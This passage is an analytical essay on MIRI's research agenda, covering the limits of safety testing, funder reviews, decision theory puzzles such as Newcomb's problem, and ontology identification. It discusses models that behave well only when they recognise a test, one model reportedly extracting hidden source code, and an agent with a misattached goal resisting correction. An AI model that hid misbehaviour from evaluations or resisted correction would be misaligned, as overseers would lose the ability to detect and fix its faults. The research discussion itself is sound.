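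Whether passing tests is enough depends on how the system will be used. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in no more than about 1 in 1,000 similar cases. If it handles a million such cases a day, it could fail about 1,000 times a day. That may be acceptable for a program that sorts photographs, but not for one that could cause a catastrophe with a single failure. The calculation also doesn't apply to cases that differ from the tests. If a diamond maximizer passed all its tests before it learned nuclear physics, its designers could not infer from the results what it would do afterwards.

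Evaluation awareness weakens tests further. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases when it does not recognize a test, and never when it does. If it recognizes 2 per cent of tests, its developers will see it misbehave in 9.8 per cent of tests. If it recognizes 20.6 per cent, they will see it misbehave in about 7.9 per cent, which is still a clear warning. If it recognizes every test, they will see nothing wrong. The Apollo finding makes a special theory of self-knowledge look less necessary, but it also gives people less reason to rely on tests.

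None of this proves that warnings will come too late. Present systems often fail in ways that people notice, as when METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code. According to the page on ontological crises at the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, people might detect a change in an AI's ontology and safely fix it, or they might not notice it until something goes wrong. If failures first appear in weaker systems and gradually get worse, developers can learn from them. The premise is most convincing for a system that changes quickly after its last test and that nobody can switch off or correct.

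### Whether theory has to come first

Soares and Fallenstein want designers to know exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why that system will solve it. Nobody can explain why a particular system will work until it exists, but researchers can state the problem beforehand.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows with necessity from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too big for any computer to search, but Shannon's description makes clear what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein hope to find a similar description for general intelligence.

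The chess example shows how useful an impractical theory can be. But Shannon knew the rules of chess and could say exactly what counted as a win, and chess programmers could learn from thousands of lost games without doing any harm. For an AI in the real world, nobody can yet define success in terms of the AI's own model, which is the problem of ontology identification. The chess example shows why such a definition is desirable but gives little reason to expect that theorists can find one.

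Soares and Fallenstein accept that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them. They expect that people could reach superintelligence with poorly understood methods, but claim that nobody would then be able to align the result. The success of language models therefore doesn't refute their argument. Engineers built these very capable predictors without a theory of embedded learning, which Soares and Fallenstein had allowed for, but that doesn't show that people can trust the predictors with control over anything important.

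Their argument for starting early is more modest. They expected smarter-than-human AI to be perhaps decades away and accepted that early work might prove irrelevant, but they thought being unprepared would be much worse. The argument supports some early work on alignment, but it applies equally to research on learned systems, so it doesn't show which problems should come first.

### The 2016 reviews

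In 2016, while considering a grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous experts, four of them its own technical advisers, to review recent papers on part of the agenda. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, quotes and answers their reports on three papers. These papers are about logical uncertainty and systems that reason about their own proofs, so the reviews are only indirect evidence on ontology identification and naturalized induction.

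One outside reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but not about the particular problems, and thought the researchers lacked "computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that did not suit established methods, because it could add more there than on questions many others were already studying.

One adviser wanted to know whether a given system behaves reasonably, not what it would do with unlimited computation. The adviser's example of better research was work on Q-learning, a common method of learning from rewards. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good situations are, and they developed a corrected version that improved the performance of real systems. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

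The same review made a sharper criticism, that perfect reasoning is different from safe reasoning. A system that misses some pattern can be safe if it knows how uncertain it is, while one guaranteed to find the pattern eventually can be dangerous if it is wrongly confident in the meantime. This applies to most of the mathematical models of embedded learners, since a long-run guarantee does not protect an agent from a fatal mistake early on, such as dropping an anvil on itself. Soares replied that MIRI was not aiming for perfection and was using simple models to fill the most basic gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning.

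One adviser connected the papers to ontology identification. The adviser suggested that if designers defined an AI's goal in terms of atoms and the AI later realized that atoms are not fundamental, a theory of logical uncertainty might help it reason about such rough concepts. Soares more or less agreed, and expected that tools for logical uncertainty could also describe abstract, high-level reasoning. If he is right, some progress on ontology identification could come from work that isn't about goals.

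The most useful part of the exchange concerns whether people will ever understand the reasoning of advanced AI systems in a principled way. An adviser thought this unlikely, given the recent history of AI, and Soares agreed that it would not happen by default. He traced their disagreement to how hard it is to align an AI without such an understanding and whether basic research can change which kind of advanced AI people build first. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about alignment and more optimistic about the influence of research.

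Soares had also predicted the reviews. For one of the papers, he gave only a 20 per cent chance that the advisers would consider its contribution to reducing AI risk good, and a 45 per cent chance that they would consider it bad. He attributed much of the difficulty to how MIRI chooses questions. Its researchers usually imagine designing an aligned AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and look for obstacles that would remain even then, rather than working backwards from an imagined disaster. Deciding which obstacles deserve attention takes mathematical intuition, which Soares found very hard to pass on. Good mathematicians may work this way, but it leaves a funder with little to check until the results come in.

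### Dewey's and Taylor's accounts

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a fuller critique in 2017. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* calls it a very well-articulated summary of the programme. Dewey agreed with most of MIRI's criticisms of AIXI and Solomonoff induction. He also agreed that people should worry about any advanced AI if they can't explain its reasoning in a way that makes them confident in it. But he doubted that MIRI's theories would provide such an explanation.

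Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, and two accomplished researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. He also counted it against the programme that few AI researchers supported it. He put the chance that the programme would significantly help to build aligned AI at about 20 per cent, assuming that researchers brought it to maturity and did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because the theory would add little if other approaches succeeded, above all training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He warned that some of his views were very likely mistaken, though he did not know which.

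Open Philanthropy spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for the programme. The version Dewey found most convincing is that people who do not understand what they are building make many mistakes, and that with advanced AI even small mistakes could be catastrophic. This argument does not depend on any specific way an AI could fail or any specific problem in the agenda.

The generality of this reason is a problem for the argument from anvils and diamonds. If the real reason for the research is that fundamental understanding prevents mistakes nobody has thought of, then the two problems are valuable as ways to gain that understanding. Someone who accepted that reason could just as well study how neural networks generalize, which is also basic science.

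Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, explained its motives in an account that MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recommended. Taylor distinguishes reasoning that designers understand from reasoning that develops inside a system without their understanding it. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, understood the search through possible moves and the training procedure, but not how the trained network judged a position.

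According to Taylor, MIRI expected the first AI systems with decisive power over the world to be good at planning towards goals. Without deliberate effort, this planning would develop in parts of the systems that nobody understands. It would probably be aimed at a goal that nobody chose, and the result would be a catastrophe. MIRI hoped to prevent this by finding a simple core of good reasoning and having people build AI around it.

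Each step of this account is open to question. A conversation between Taylor and a colleague prompted it, and the colleague's main doubt was whether the first decisive systems would plan in a fully general way. AlphaGo, for example, plans its moves well but has no notion of the physical world. Taylor acknowledged that nobody had clearly argued for studying the particular topics on MIRI's list and that the choice rested mostly on intuitions. In a comment, Soares denied that people need to understand good reasoning before they can build a powerful AI, and said he would be less worried if they did need to. He thought this understanding would help them build systems whose planning happens in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes".

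Taylor's account is closer to Yudkowsky's remark about Eurisko than to the story of the anvil. In both the account and the remark, the danger is powerful reasoning that nobody can inspect, whether or not it makes mistakes about its own hardware. An AI that solved naturalized induction for itself, somewhere inside a network, would be no safer as a result and might be more dangerous.

A comment on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a blog post in which the researcher Victoria Krakovna defends the programme. She argued that a research direction is worthwhile if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions, and that MIRI relied on a combination of assumptions that nobody else was exploring. This supports continuing the work but doesn't show that it should be the main priority. A funder with a 10 per cent estimate like Dewey's could accept the argument and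 support a few researchers.

### The programme after 2017

By early 2017, MIRI and Christiano, who was then at OpenAI, were following different research directions. MIRI's best-known result of the period was logical induction, which Soares said had already produced some early ideas in decision theory. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant presented ontology identification and naturalized induction as parts of embedded agency. Christiano went on to study learned systems, and in 2021 he and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center restated ontology identification as a question about neural networks. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, describe MIRI's approach as one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

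Whether the programme has succeeded depends on its aim. In an email that Soares published with his comments on the reviews, Yudkowsky wrote that most of the benefit comes from stating problems clearly enough that people can see they are unsolved. He expected solutions that work in real systems to come much later and to have very simple cores. By this standard, the work on ontology identification has done well, because it gave Christiano and his colleagues a precise question to adapt. But if the aim was a theory that engineers could use to build an AI they understand, nobody has come close to producing one.

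Soares's hope that basic research would change which kind of AI came first has not come true either. In 2016, he compared that change to the move from expert systems, which follow rules that people write, to deep learning. Ten years later, the most capable systems are still trained neural networks, and their reasoning is the kind that Taylor said designers do not understand.

Someone who still believes that theory must come first can try to speed up the theory or slow down the construction of AI. In their 2025 book for general readers, Soares and Yudkowsky call for a halt. Their proposal fits the agenda's claim that misaligned AI is easier to build than aligned AI, but it no longer relies on researchers solving the two problems before someone builds a superintelligence.

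Formal work has still continued. Hutter, whose AIXI was the agenda's main example of an incomplete theory, co-wrote the 2025 analysis of how joint AIXI fails when it predicts its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues followed in November of that year with their work on universes that include the agent, and Kusum followed in 2026 with results on prediction with reflective oracles. These papers address questions Soares asked in 2015, but none shows how to apply the answers to a trained network.

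## How the two problems compare with decision theory as priorities

MIRI's agenda listed decision theory next to realistic world-models as a subject to study early. Decision theorists ask how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals, and what it means to say that something would happen if the agent acted differently. Anyone with limited time or money has to decide how much to spend on decision theory instead of ontology identification or naturalized induction.

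### Newcomb's problem

The best-known puzzle in decision theory is Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already filled the boxes and left. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both.

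One way to reason is to treat the choice as evidence of what the predictor expected. Taking only the closed box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus $1,000, or $11,000. The calculation favours taking only the closed box whenever the predictions are right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

A causal reasoner objects that the choice can no longer affect what is in the boxes. If the closed box is full with probability $p$, taking it alone is worth $p$ × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever $p$ is. So the reasoner takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

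Bensinger published a conversation between MIRI researchers and two philosophers at Open Philanthropy as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, with short definitions of the main theories. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the action with the best causal consequences. Under *evidential decision theory*, it chooses the action that makes the best outcome likely, given that the agent has chosen that action. Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, it does what it would have committed to doing before it observed anything.

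A commenter on Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction – a challenge for evidential and causal decision theory* (2017) describes a blackmail problem in which evidential and updateless agents act differently. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and may send her a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't.

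An evidential agent that receives this letter pays, because paying is excellent evidence that the house has no termites, even though it doesn't get rid of any. Suppose that 1 per cent of houses have termites. Homeowners who would pay get the letter whenever their house is clean, so they lose $10,990 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000). Homeowners who would refuse lose $10,000 on average. An updateless agent compares these two policies and refuses. An evidential agent would also commit to refusing if it could do so before the letter came.

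What an agent knows about itself can also change its choice. Suppose Newcomb's predictor relies entirely on a questionnaire that the player filled in last week and still remembers. Once the player takes the answers into account, the choice gives no further evidence about the closed box, so an evidential agent takes both boxes, as a causal agent would. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski argues more generally that an evidential agent learns to take both boxes if the predictor can't predict the agent's choice better than the agent can. He thinks even a causal agent might learn to take one box if the predictor is perfect, because no experiment would show the agent that its choice has no effect. He admits that this depends on contentious assumptions about how a causal agent learns.

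### Actions that the agent does not take

To compare its options, an agent needs an account of what would happen if it took each one. Soares and Fallenstein show why this is difficult by considering a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. The agent will take exactly one action, so to judge the others, it has to imagine its program producing an output that it does not produce, which cannot happen in any consistent world.

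Ordinary logic is a poor guide to these imaginary cases. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the agent could prove that it will take the $5, it could therefore prove that it will get nothing if it takes the $10. An agent that relies on such proofs would then take the $5, which makes the proof correct. This is clearly a bad decision, but it is hard to say which rule of reasoning the agent should have followed.

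The difficulty gets worse when an agent interacts with copies of itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its perfect copy, where neither can physically affect the other. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The two programs always act alike, so the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 each. An agent that uses causal decision theory treats its opponent's move as fixed and defects, so both players get 1.

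The answer is less obvious when the opponent is only similar to the agent. If it makes the same move as the agent 98 per cent of the time, the evidential calculation gives an expected 2.94 points for cooperating and 1.06 for defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected score whenever the players match more than two thirds of the time. But how often their moves matched in the past does not establish what the opponent would do if the agent acted differently, and Soares and Fallenstein treat that as an open question.

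Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked Demski a practical version of this question, which was how many votes a person should expect to add by voting, given that other voters resemble them. Demski answered that it depends on how strongly their decisions correlate. He thought the effect would usually be small, because very few people let such unusual considerations influence their vote.

### Whether an agent has to find itself first

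Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure that takes an environment, an agent embedded in it and a set of preferences, and identifies the best action available to the agent. A real machine would have to learn a description of its environment, which is the subject of naturalized induction, and connect its preferences to that description, which is ontology identification. In this sense, a complete theory of choice for a real machine depends on solving the other two problems.

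Researchers can still work on decision theory before anyone has solved ontology identification or naturalized induction. Newcomb's problem fully describes the boxes, the predictor and the value of money, so nobody has to extract these from a world-model. To test whether decision theory depends on the two problems, researchers would have to check whether its theories still work when the agent has to find itself in a physical world.

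Oesterheld argues that naturalized induction poses a problem for both causal and evidential decision theory. Suppose an agent has five equally probable models of the world. Two contain no agents, and one contains an agent that sees something different from what this agent sees. Ruling out those three leaves two models with a probability of one half each. In one, the agent with the matching observation goes left, and in the other it goes right. An evidential agent goes in the direction taken in the better world. This assumes that the agent can tell which models contain it, which requires the kind of bridge between experience and physics that Bensinger described.

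Oesterheld then shows how much an agent's decision can depend on the bridge. In his problem One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same goal sit in separate rooms. Pressing the button in room 1 creates 1 unit of utility, and pressing the button in room 2 destroys 50. The agent knows that the one in room 1 is an instance of itself but has to decide whether the one in room 2 is too. In One Button Per World, the two agents belong to different possible worlds, only one of which is real.

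| Problem | Does the second agent count as an instance? | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | Yes | Does not press | Does not press |
| One Button Per Agent | No | Presses | Does not press |
| One Button Per World | Yes | Does not press | Does not press |
| One Button Per World | No | Presses | Presses |

In One Button Per Agent, a causal agent that is equally likely to be in either room values pressing at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50, or −24.5. If it is certain that it is in room 1, it values pressing at 1. The evidential agent refuses in both cases because the two agents' choices are so strongly correlated that it expects a total of −49 if it presses.

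One Button Per World is a problem for the evidential agent too. If the agent in the second world doesn't count as an instance of the evidential agent, then nobody in that world has the evidential agent's observations. The evidential agent concludes that the second world isn't real, so pressing seems safe. If the second agent does count, the second world could be real and the evidential agent could lose 50 by pressing. The physical facts are the same in both cases, and only the rule for identifying instances differs.

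Oesterheld doubts that anyone can find the correct rule, because he suspects there is no objective fact about whether a physical process carries out a given algorithm. He also considers identifying instances of an algorithm by their outputs, but rejects this because two different sorting programs always produce the same list, yet go through very different steps.

Oesterheld's alternative is for the agent to add an imaginary, non-physical copy of itself to each model and reason as if it were that copy. The agent then never has to decide which worlds contain it, and it judges an action by how the copy's choice correlates with events in the physical world. This doesn't work for an ordinary causal agent, because the imaginary copy cannot cause anything, so every action would look equally good. Oesterheld suggests that a causal theorist could count logical connections as a kind of causation, and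 he understood that most people at MIRI preferred this approach.

A commenter on the post replied that the original updateless theory already handled the problem in the same way and was simpler. Oesterheld agreed that updateless theories avoid bridges but said he had reached that conclusion for a different reason. If they are right, naturalized induction is much less of a problem for updateless theorists than for causal and evidential theorists.

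Avoiding the bridge has a drawback, however. An updateless agent in One Button Per World still takes the second world into account even if that world obviously contains no copy of it. Oesterheld writes that it never presses the button. With his payoffs, this is true if the agent gives the second world a probability of more than 1 in 51 (about 2 per cent) and expects its own choice to match the one made there. An agent that never rules out a world relies heavily on the probabilities it started with. Demski calls this a basic problem for the updateless theory and asks which prior the agent should use, how much it should pretend not to know, and whether realistic agents have a prior at all. Soares asked almost the same questions about naturalized induction. The updateless reply therefore removes the need to find the agent within a world, but not the need to decide which worlds to consider and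 how to weigh them.

The two problems depend less on decision theory than decision theory depends on them. Arbital's page *Ontology identification* stipulates that the diamond maximizer meets no agents similar to itself, which removes most puzzles about predictors and copies, but the agent still cannot identify diamonds in its model of the world. Naturalized induction is harder to separate from decision theory, because an embedded learner's own actions are among the events it has to predict. Joint AIXI, for example, treats its actions as evidence about the world, and decision theorists dispute whether it should.

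Soares and Fallenstein also identify logical uncertainty as a subject that both naturalized induction and decision theory seem to need. An agent that was logically uncertain about its own program's output could treat its possible actions as open, so it would be less strange to ask what would follow from each. Logical uncertainty is therefore a good candidate for early work, whichever of the other subjects matters more.

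### What a failure would cost

One argument for prioritizing ontology identification over decision theory is that a goal attached to the wrong thing misdirects everything the agent does, and the agent has no reason to correct it. But an agent with a flawed decision theory may notice that it is getting poor results and adopt a better one.

The claim about goals is strong when the mistake is large. Suppose an agent was meant to make diamonds, but its goal refers to sand. It can make 1,000 units of sand, or let its programmers correct it and then make 1 unit of diamond. By its current goal, these options are worth 1,000 and 0, so it resists correction. Soares and Fallenstein say that agents have this incentive by default to preserve their preferences. They add that making an agent uncertain about its values doesn't fully remove the problem, because the agent could still resist changes to a faulty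 rule for resolving that uncertainty.

But not every misattached goal spoils every outcome. A diamond maximizer that excludes carbon-13 still makes real diamonds, though it uses more resources to do so. The damage depends on how far the mistaken goal departs from the intended one and on how hard the agent pursues the mistaken goal where the two differ. People can also repair the goal if they notice the error while they still control the system.

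An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) will only partly repair its own decision procedure. Suppose it learns on Monday that a predictor will examine its program on Tuesday and offer it Newcomb's boxes on Wednesday. Rewriting itself on Monday to take one box can cause the predictor to fill the closed box, so it should make the change. If the predictor examined the program on Sunday, rewriting it on Monday can't affect the boxes, and the agent will still take both. Researchers call the decision procedure that a CDT agent would choose for itself "son of CDT". It cooperates with copies created after the change but treats older connections much as CDT does.

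Yudkowsky argued in a 2018 Facebook discussion that this leaves such an agent open to exploitation. His example was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and rejection leaves both with nothing. The causal agent's rival is what he calls a logical decision theorist, an agent that considers what follows from its algorithm having a particular output. If the rival predictably rejects any offer below $9.99, a causal agent offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. According to Yudkowsky, son of CDT would lose in the same way, because the causal agent sees no way for its choice of successor to influence a policy the rival has already adopted.

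Michael Cohen, who argued that an aligned causal agent would be good enough, questioned whether the rival could identify its victims. A causal agent can create many kinds of successor, and the rival would need a rule for deciding which to treat as descendants. Another participant added that a successor could conceal where it came from. These objections weaken the claim that exploitation is inevitable, but they don't show that a causal agent would always repair itself in time, especially against a rival that knows its history.

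Cohen's more important objection was that the first superintelligent AI could stop anyone from building a rival. It would then have nobody to bargain with, so if its goal were right, its flawed decision theory would do very little harm. The clearest difference between the two failures is that a wrong goal does harm even if the agent is alone, whereas the Ultimatum Game requires another powerful agent that can make predictions or commitments. This difference matters much less in a world with several advanced AIs.

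People also disagree about whether decision procedures are more open to correction than goals. In a later discussion of why MIRI's predecessor gave priority to decision theory, one commenter argued that decision theories are more like values than factual beliefs, because causal and evidential agents would rewrite themselves into different kinds of agent. Another replied that beliefs don't always converge either, because an agent never comes to believe something it gives zero probability. The second commenter expected decision theories to converge within broad groups. If the first commenter is right, an agent that likes its decision theory has as little reason to change it as a sand maximizer has to change its goal.

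The repair could also go wrong. Wei Dai worried less that an AI would keep using causal decision theory than that it would reason badly about harder problems. For example, an AI could weaken its bargaining position by simulating another agent for too long. The other agent would then have an incentive to commit to accepting only deals in its own favour, because it would know that the AI would see the commitment.

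Failures of naturalized induction fall in between. A learner with wrong beliefs about its hardware can correct them from experience if it gives the truth some probability and survives long enough. An AIXI-like agent cannot correct its beliefs about its own decision-making this way. But many of its mistakes, like dropping an anvil on its computer, would make it less capable, and people might notice them before giving it any power. The simulators who could take control of a learner's predictions are more worrying, because the learner could appear to work well until an important decision.

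### What each subject has produced

Decision theorists have some precise results. Soares and Fallenstein cite 2014 work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's code. One such program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

Two copies of this program cooperate, although it may seem that each would wait forever for the other. Let $C$ be the statement that both cooperate. If $C$ has a proof, each program can find it and will cooperate, so $C$ is true. The programs can prove this conditional about themselves. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if $C$ is provable, then $C$" can also prove $C$, so each program finds the proof it is searching for. No such proof exists against an opponent that always defects, so the program defects and cannot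 be exploited.

This result handles a case in which causal reasoning does badly. However, the programs can read each other's code exactly and search through very long proofs, while people and AI systems usually have to rely on imperfect predictions. Soares and Fallenstein ask what an agent should do when its opponent matches it only 98 per cent of the time, and the result gives no general method for that.

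The main questions in decision theory remain unsettled. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant describes three separate choices: whether an agent should think of itself as an algorithm or as a physical object, whether it should use causal or evidential reasoning, and whether it should be updateless. Demski thinks nearly everyone who has thought hard about the subject agrees that an agent controls what sufficiently similar agents do. He considers the other two choices still under debate, and at times he has thought updatelessness is doomed.

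Garrabrant partly believes that an ideal reasoner should be evidential and updateless, but that a real agent could do terribly if it pretended to be ideal. Demski expects better concepts to remove this conflict, because good advice about rationality should also be good for agents with limited computing power. His example is logical induction, an ideal that has guarantees and that a large but finite computer could run.

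More recent discussion has not settled the foundations of decision theory. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) says it is unclear what metaphysics makes sense for counterfactuals about logic. Wei Dai eventually moved most of his effort from decision theory to metaphilosophy, the study of how people solve philosophical problems, and wrote that most of the problems he had hoped to solve were still wide open.

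Decision theory has no clear lead in formal progress, because the theorems about idealized embedded learners and natural latents, like its own results, are precise but hold under narrow conditions. Ontology identification is most closely connected to present AI systems, because eliciting latent knowledge is a question about trained networks. Engineers have not gotten such a specific question from Newcomb's problem or the anvil problem.

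In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, Wei Dai argues that people can recognize an advance more easily in decision theory than in other parts of philosophy, because a proposed decision theory has to solve many problems at once. He contrasts this with questions such as whether a physical system is having a good or bad experience. He concedes that the lack of clear progress in recent years counts against his view. Ontology identification has a similar advantage in small test cases, where researchers know which object the goal refers to and can check whether a method finds it.

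### What people could leave to a later AI

Researchers don't have to solve a problem now if an AI could safely solve it later. Christiano argues in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* that decision theory may be such a problem. The usual plan is to define how good each possible world is and have the AI estimate the expected value of the world if it takes action $a$. That requires a meaning for "if it takes action $a$". Christiano instead defines a function

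$$U'(a) = \text{how good a person would judge action } a \text{ to be, after idealized reflection.}$$

The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected $U'$. It doesn't need a decision theory from its designers, because the person's reflection would include working out which decision theory is right. Until the AI knows the answer, it can take its uncertainty into account when it acts.

Suppose this AI faces Newcomb's boxes and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the person would end up endorsing the evidential calculation and a 30 per cent chance that they would end up endorsing the causal one. Taking only the closed box is better by $979,000 on the evidential calculation, and taking both is better by $1,000 on the causal one. If the person's judgements are proportional to these amounts, taking only the closed box is better by 0.7 × $979,000 − 0.3 × $1,000, or $685,000.

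The imagined person would have to understand the consequences of each action, which could be a difficulty. Christiano doesn't think it is a serious one, since the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI it guides. A hidden benefit of an action affects the AI's choice only if the AI can anticipate that the person would approve of it.

Christiano has more doubt about what happens inside the AI. An advanced system probably won't calculate a value for every action and pick the highest. It may have to decide what to think about, and its parts may work together only because they all serve a goal about the world. It isn't clear that judgements about actions could replace such a goal. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, but thinks the case is weaker and subtler than people often assume.

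His proposal also shows why ontology identification is harder to postpone. $U'$ refers to a person and that person's judgements, so the AI has to find both in its world-model. As with answers typed on a keyboard, it must not confuse the judgements with text that it could write itself. An AI could learn a suitable concept through training, without any formal theory, but it must be able to identify the person and the judgements somehow before it can safely take over decision theory.

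Research on naturalized induction can be delayed longer. A system with a roughly correct picture of itself can improve that picture by studying its own hardware, as people have done by studying their brains. This process cannot start if the system's hypotheses exclude its own decision-making. Designers might therefore need to get only the starting point right, although nobody knows exactly how much it has to include.

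Yudkowsky has long opposed leaving philosophical problems to an AI. In 2012 he wrote that such problems are hard because people don't know what procedure would produce the right answer, not because they need too much computation for a human mind. If people knew the procedure, he argued, they could probably find the answer themselves with fairly little computing power. His objection applies equally to decision theory and to the question of what it means for a world to contain a given algorithm.

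Wei Dai replies that people may not be able to avoid such delegation. He doubts that humans will solve decision theory definitively in the foreseeable future, so he thinks any potentially superintelligent AI has to be able to find and fix the flaws in its own decision theory. He compares this to factoring a very large number, where looking for a good algorithm is easier than searching for the factors by hand. A commenter on *On the purposes of decision theory research* asked how people could trust an AI to remove such flaws if they could not check whether it had any. Wei Dai answered that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw to check against. He hopes that an AI with a roughly correct approach to philosophy would correct its remaining errors, and he thinks humans may already have such an approach. On his view, the quality of the AI's philosophical reasoning is a more urgent concern than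 the decision theory it starts with.

Yudkowsky's own plan for a first advanced AI could also let designers postpone full solutions to decision theory and ontology identification. In the 2018 discussion, he said that this AI should do a limited task that prevents others from causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. A causal agent might be acceptable for this if it thought only about a limited range of things, was not superintelligent in every field and could not freely rewrite itself. He had earlier suggested on Arbital that designers might avoid ontology identification with a similarly restricted system. A restricted first AI therefore gives little reason to rank one problem above the other.

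He still wanted designers to understand more than they put into the system. He compared this to choosing between two methods of sorting a list. He would trust a programmer who understood both methods and chose the simpler one because it was easier to debug, but not one who chose it because they couldn't understand the more complicated one. Similarly, designers who know how causal agents fail would have a better idea of what a causal AI should not be allowed to think about.

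### Recorded rankings

Cohen ranked the subjects explicitly in the same discussion. He gave a probability of more than 99 per cent that an aligned, superintelligent causal decision theorist would be enough to secure a good future. He said this view would shift resources from decision theory to ontology identification, naturalized induction and the problem of giving an AI goals about its environment that still work in new situations. He would be "pretty surprised" if people built an aligned AI without understanding how to solve these problems. In his replies, Yudkowsky disputed Cohen's optimism about causal agents but did not say whether resources should move.

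Cohen assumed that the causal agent was already aligned when he gave his figure of 99 per cent. The figure therefore covers how much decision theory matters once the agent has the right goal, but not how likely anyone is to get the goal right. It does support his ranking in one respect, since giving a sand maximizer a better decision theory would not help anyone who wanted diamonds. But it also depends on the first superintelligence having no serious rivals, which Cohen defended only by arguing that a successful one would prevent them.

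Other researchers gave reasons to study decision theory without comparing it with the two problems. Bensinger's *Comment on decision theory* says that MIRI studied the subject because puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination show that people do not yet understand what good reasoning is, and not to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". The anvil and the diamond maximizer arguably show the same lack of understanding, so his reason supports studying all three subjects.

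Soares and Fallenstein present realistic world-models and decision theory as two of several topics that meet the same criteria. Wei Dai says he is not arguing for more decision theory relative to other research, because that would require a comparison he did not make. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano questions the urgency of decision theory but doesn't compare it with ontology identification or naturalized induction. His later work on what neural networks know suggests that he saw more promise in that area, though this is an inference from how he spent his time.

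A participant in the later discussion thought decision theory had practical value because conversations about AI safety and strategy often depend on how multiple copies of one AI would coordinate, which people who rely on simple causal reasoning predict badly. A sceptic replied that these predictions require knowing which decision theories AIs will actually use, and that people can learn this without inventing a better theory. The participant, too, no longer expected quick breakthroughs from thinking harder about decision theory, but would have invested in it 15 years earlier in case it turned out to be fairly easy.

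In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant question whether the subjects should be ranked at all. They treat decision theory and the problem of modelling a world that contains the modeller as aspects of one problem, which arises because the agent is part of its environment. Work on one aspect can therefore help with another. For instance, logical induction began as a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, but it also gives decision theorists a way to describe agents that don't yet know what they will do.

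Ontology identification fits this picture less well than naturalized induction and decision theory do, because the diamond maximizer cannot identify diamonds in its world-model even when it is not embedded in its world. A complete theory of embedded agents could therefore explain how a machine models itself and makes decisions, but still leave its designers unable to locate diamonds in its world-model.
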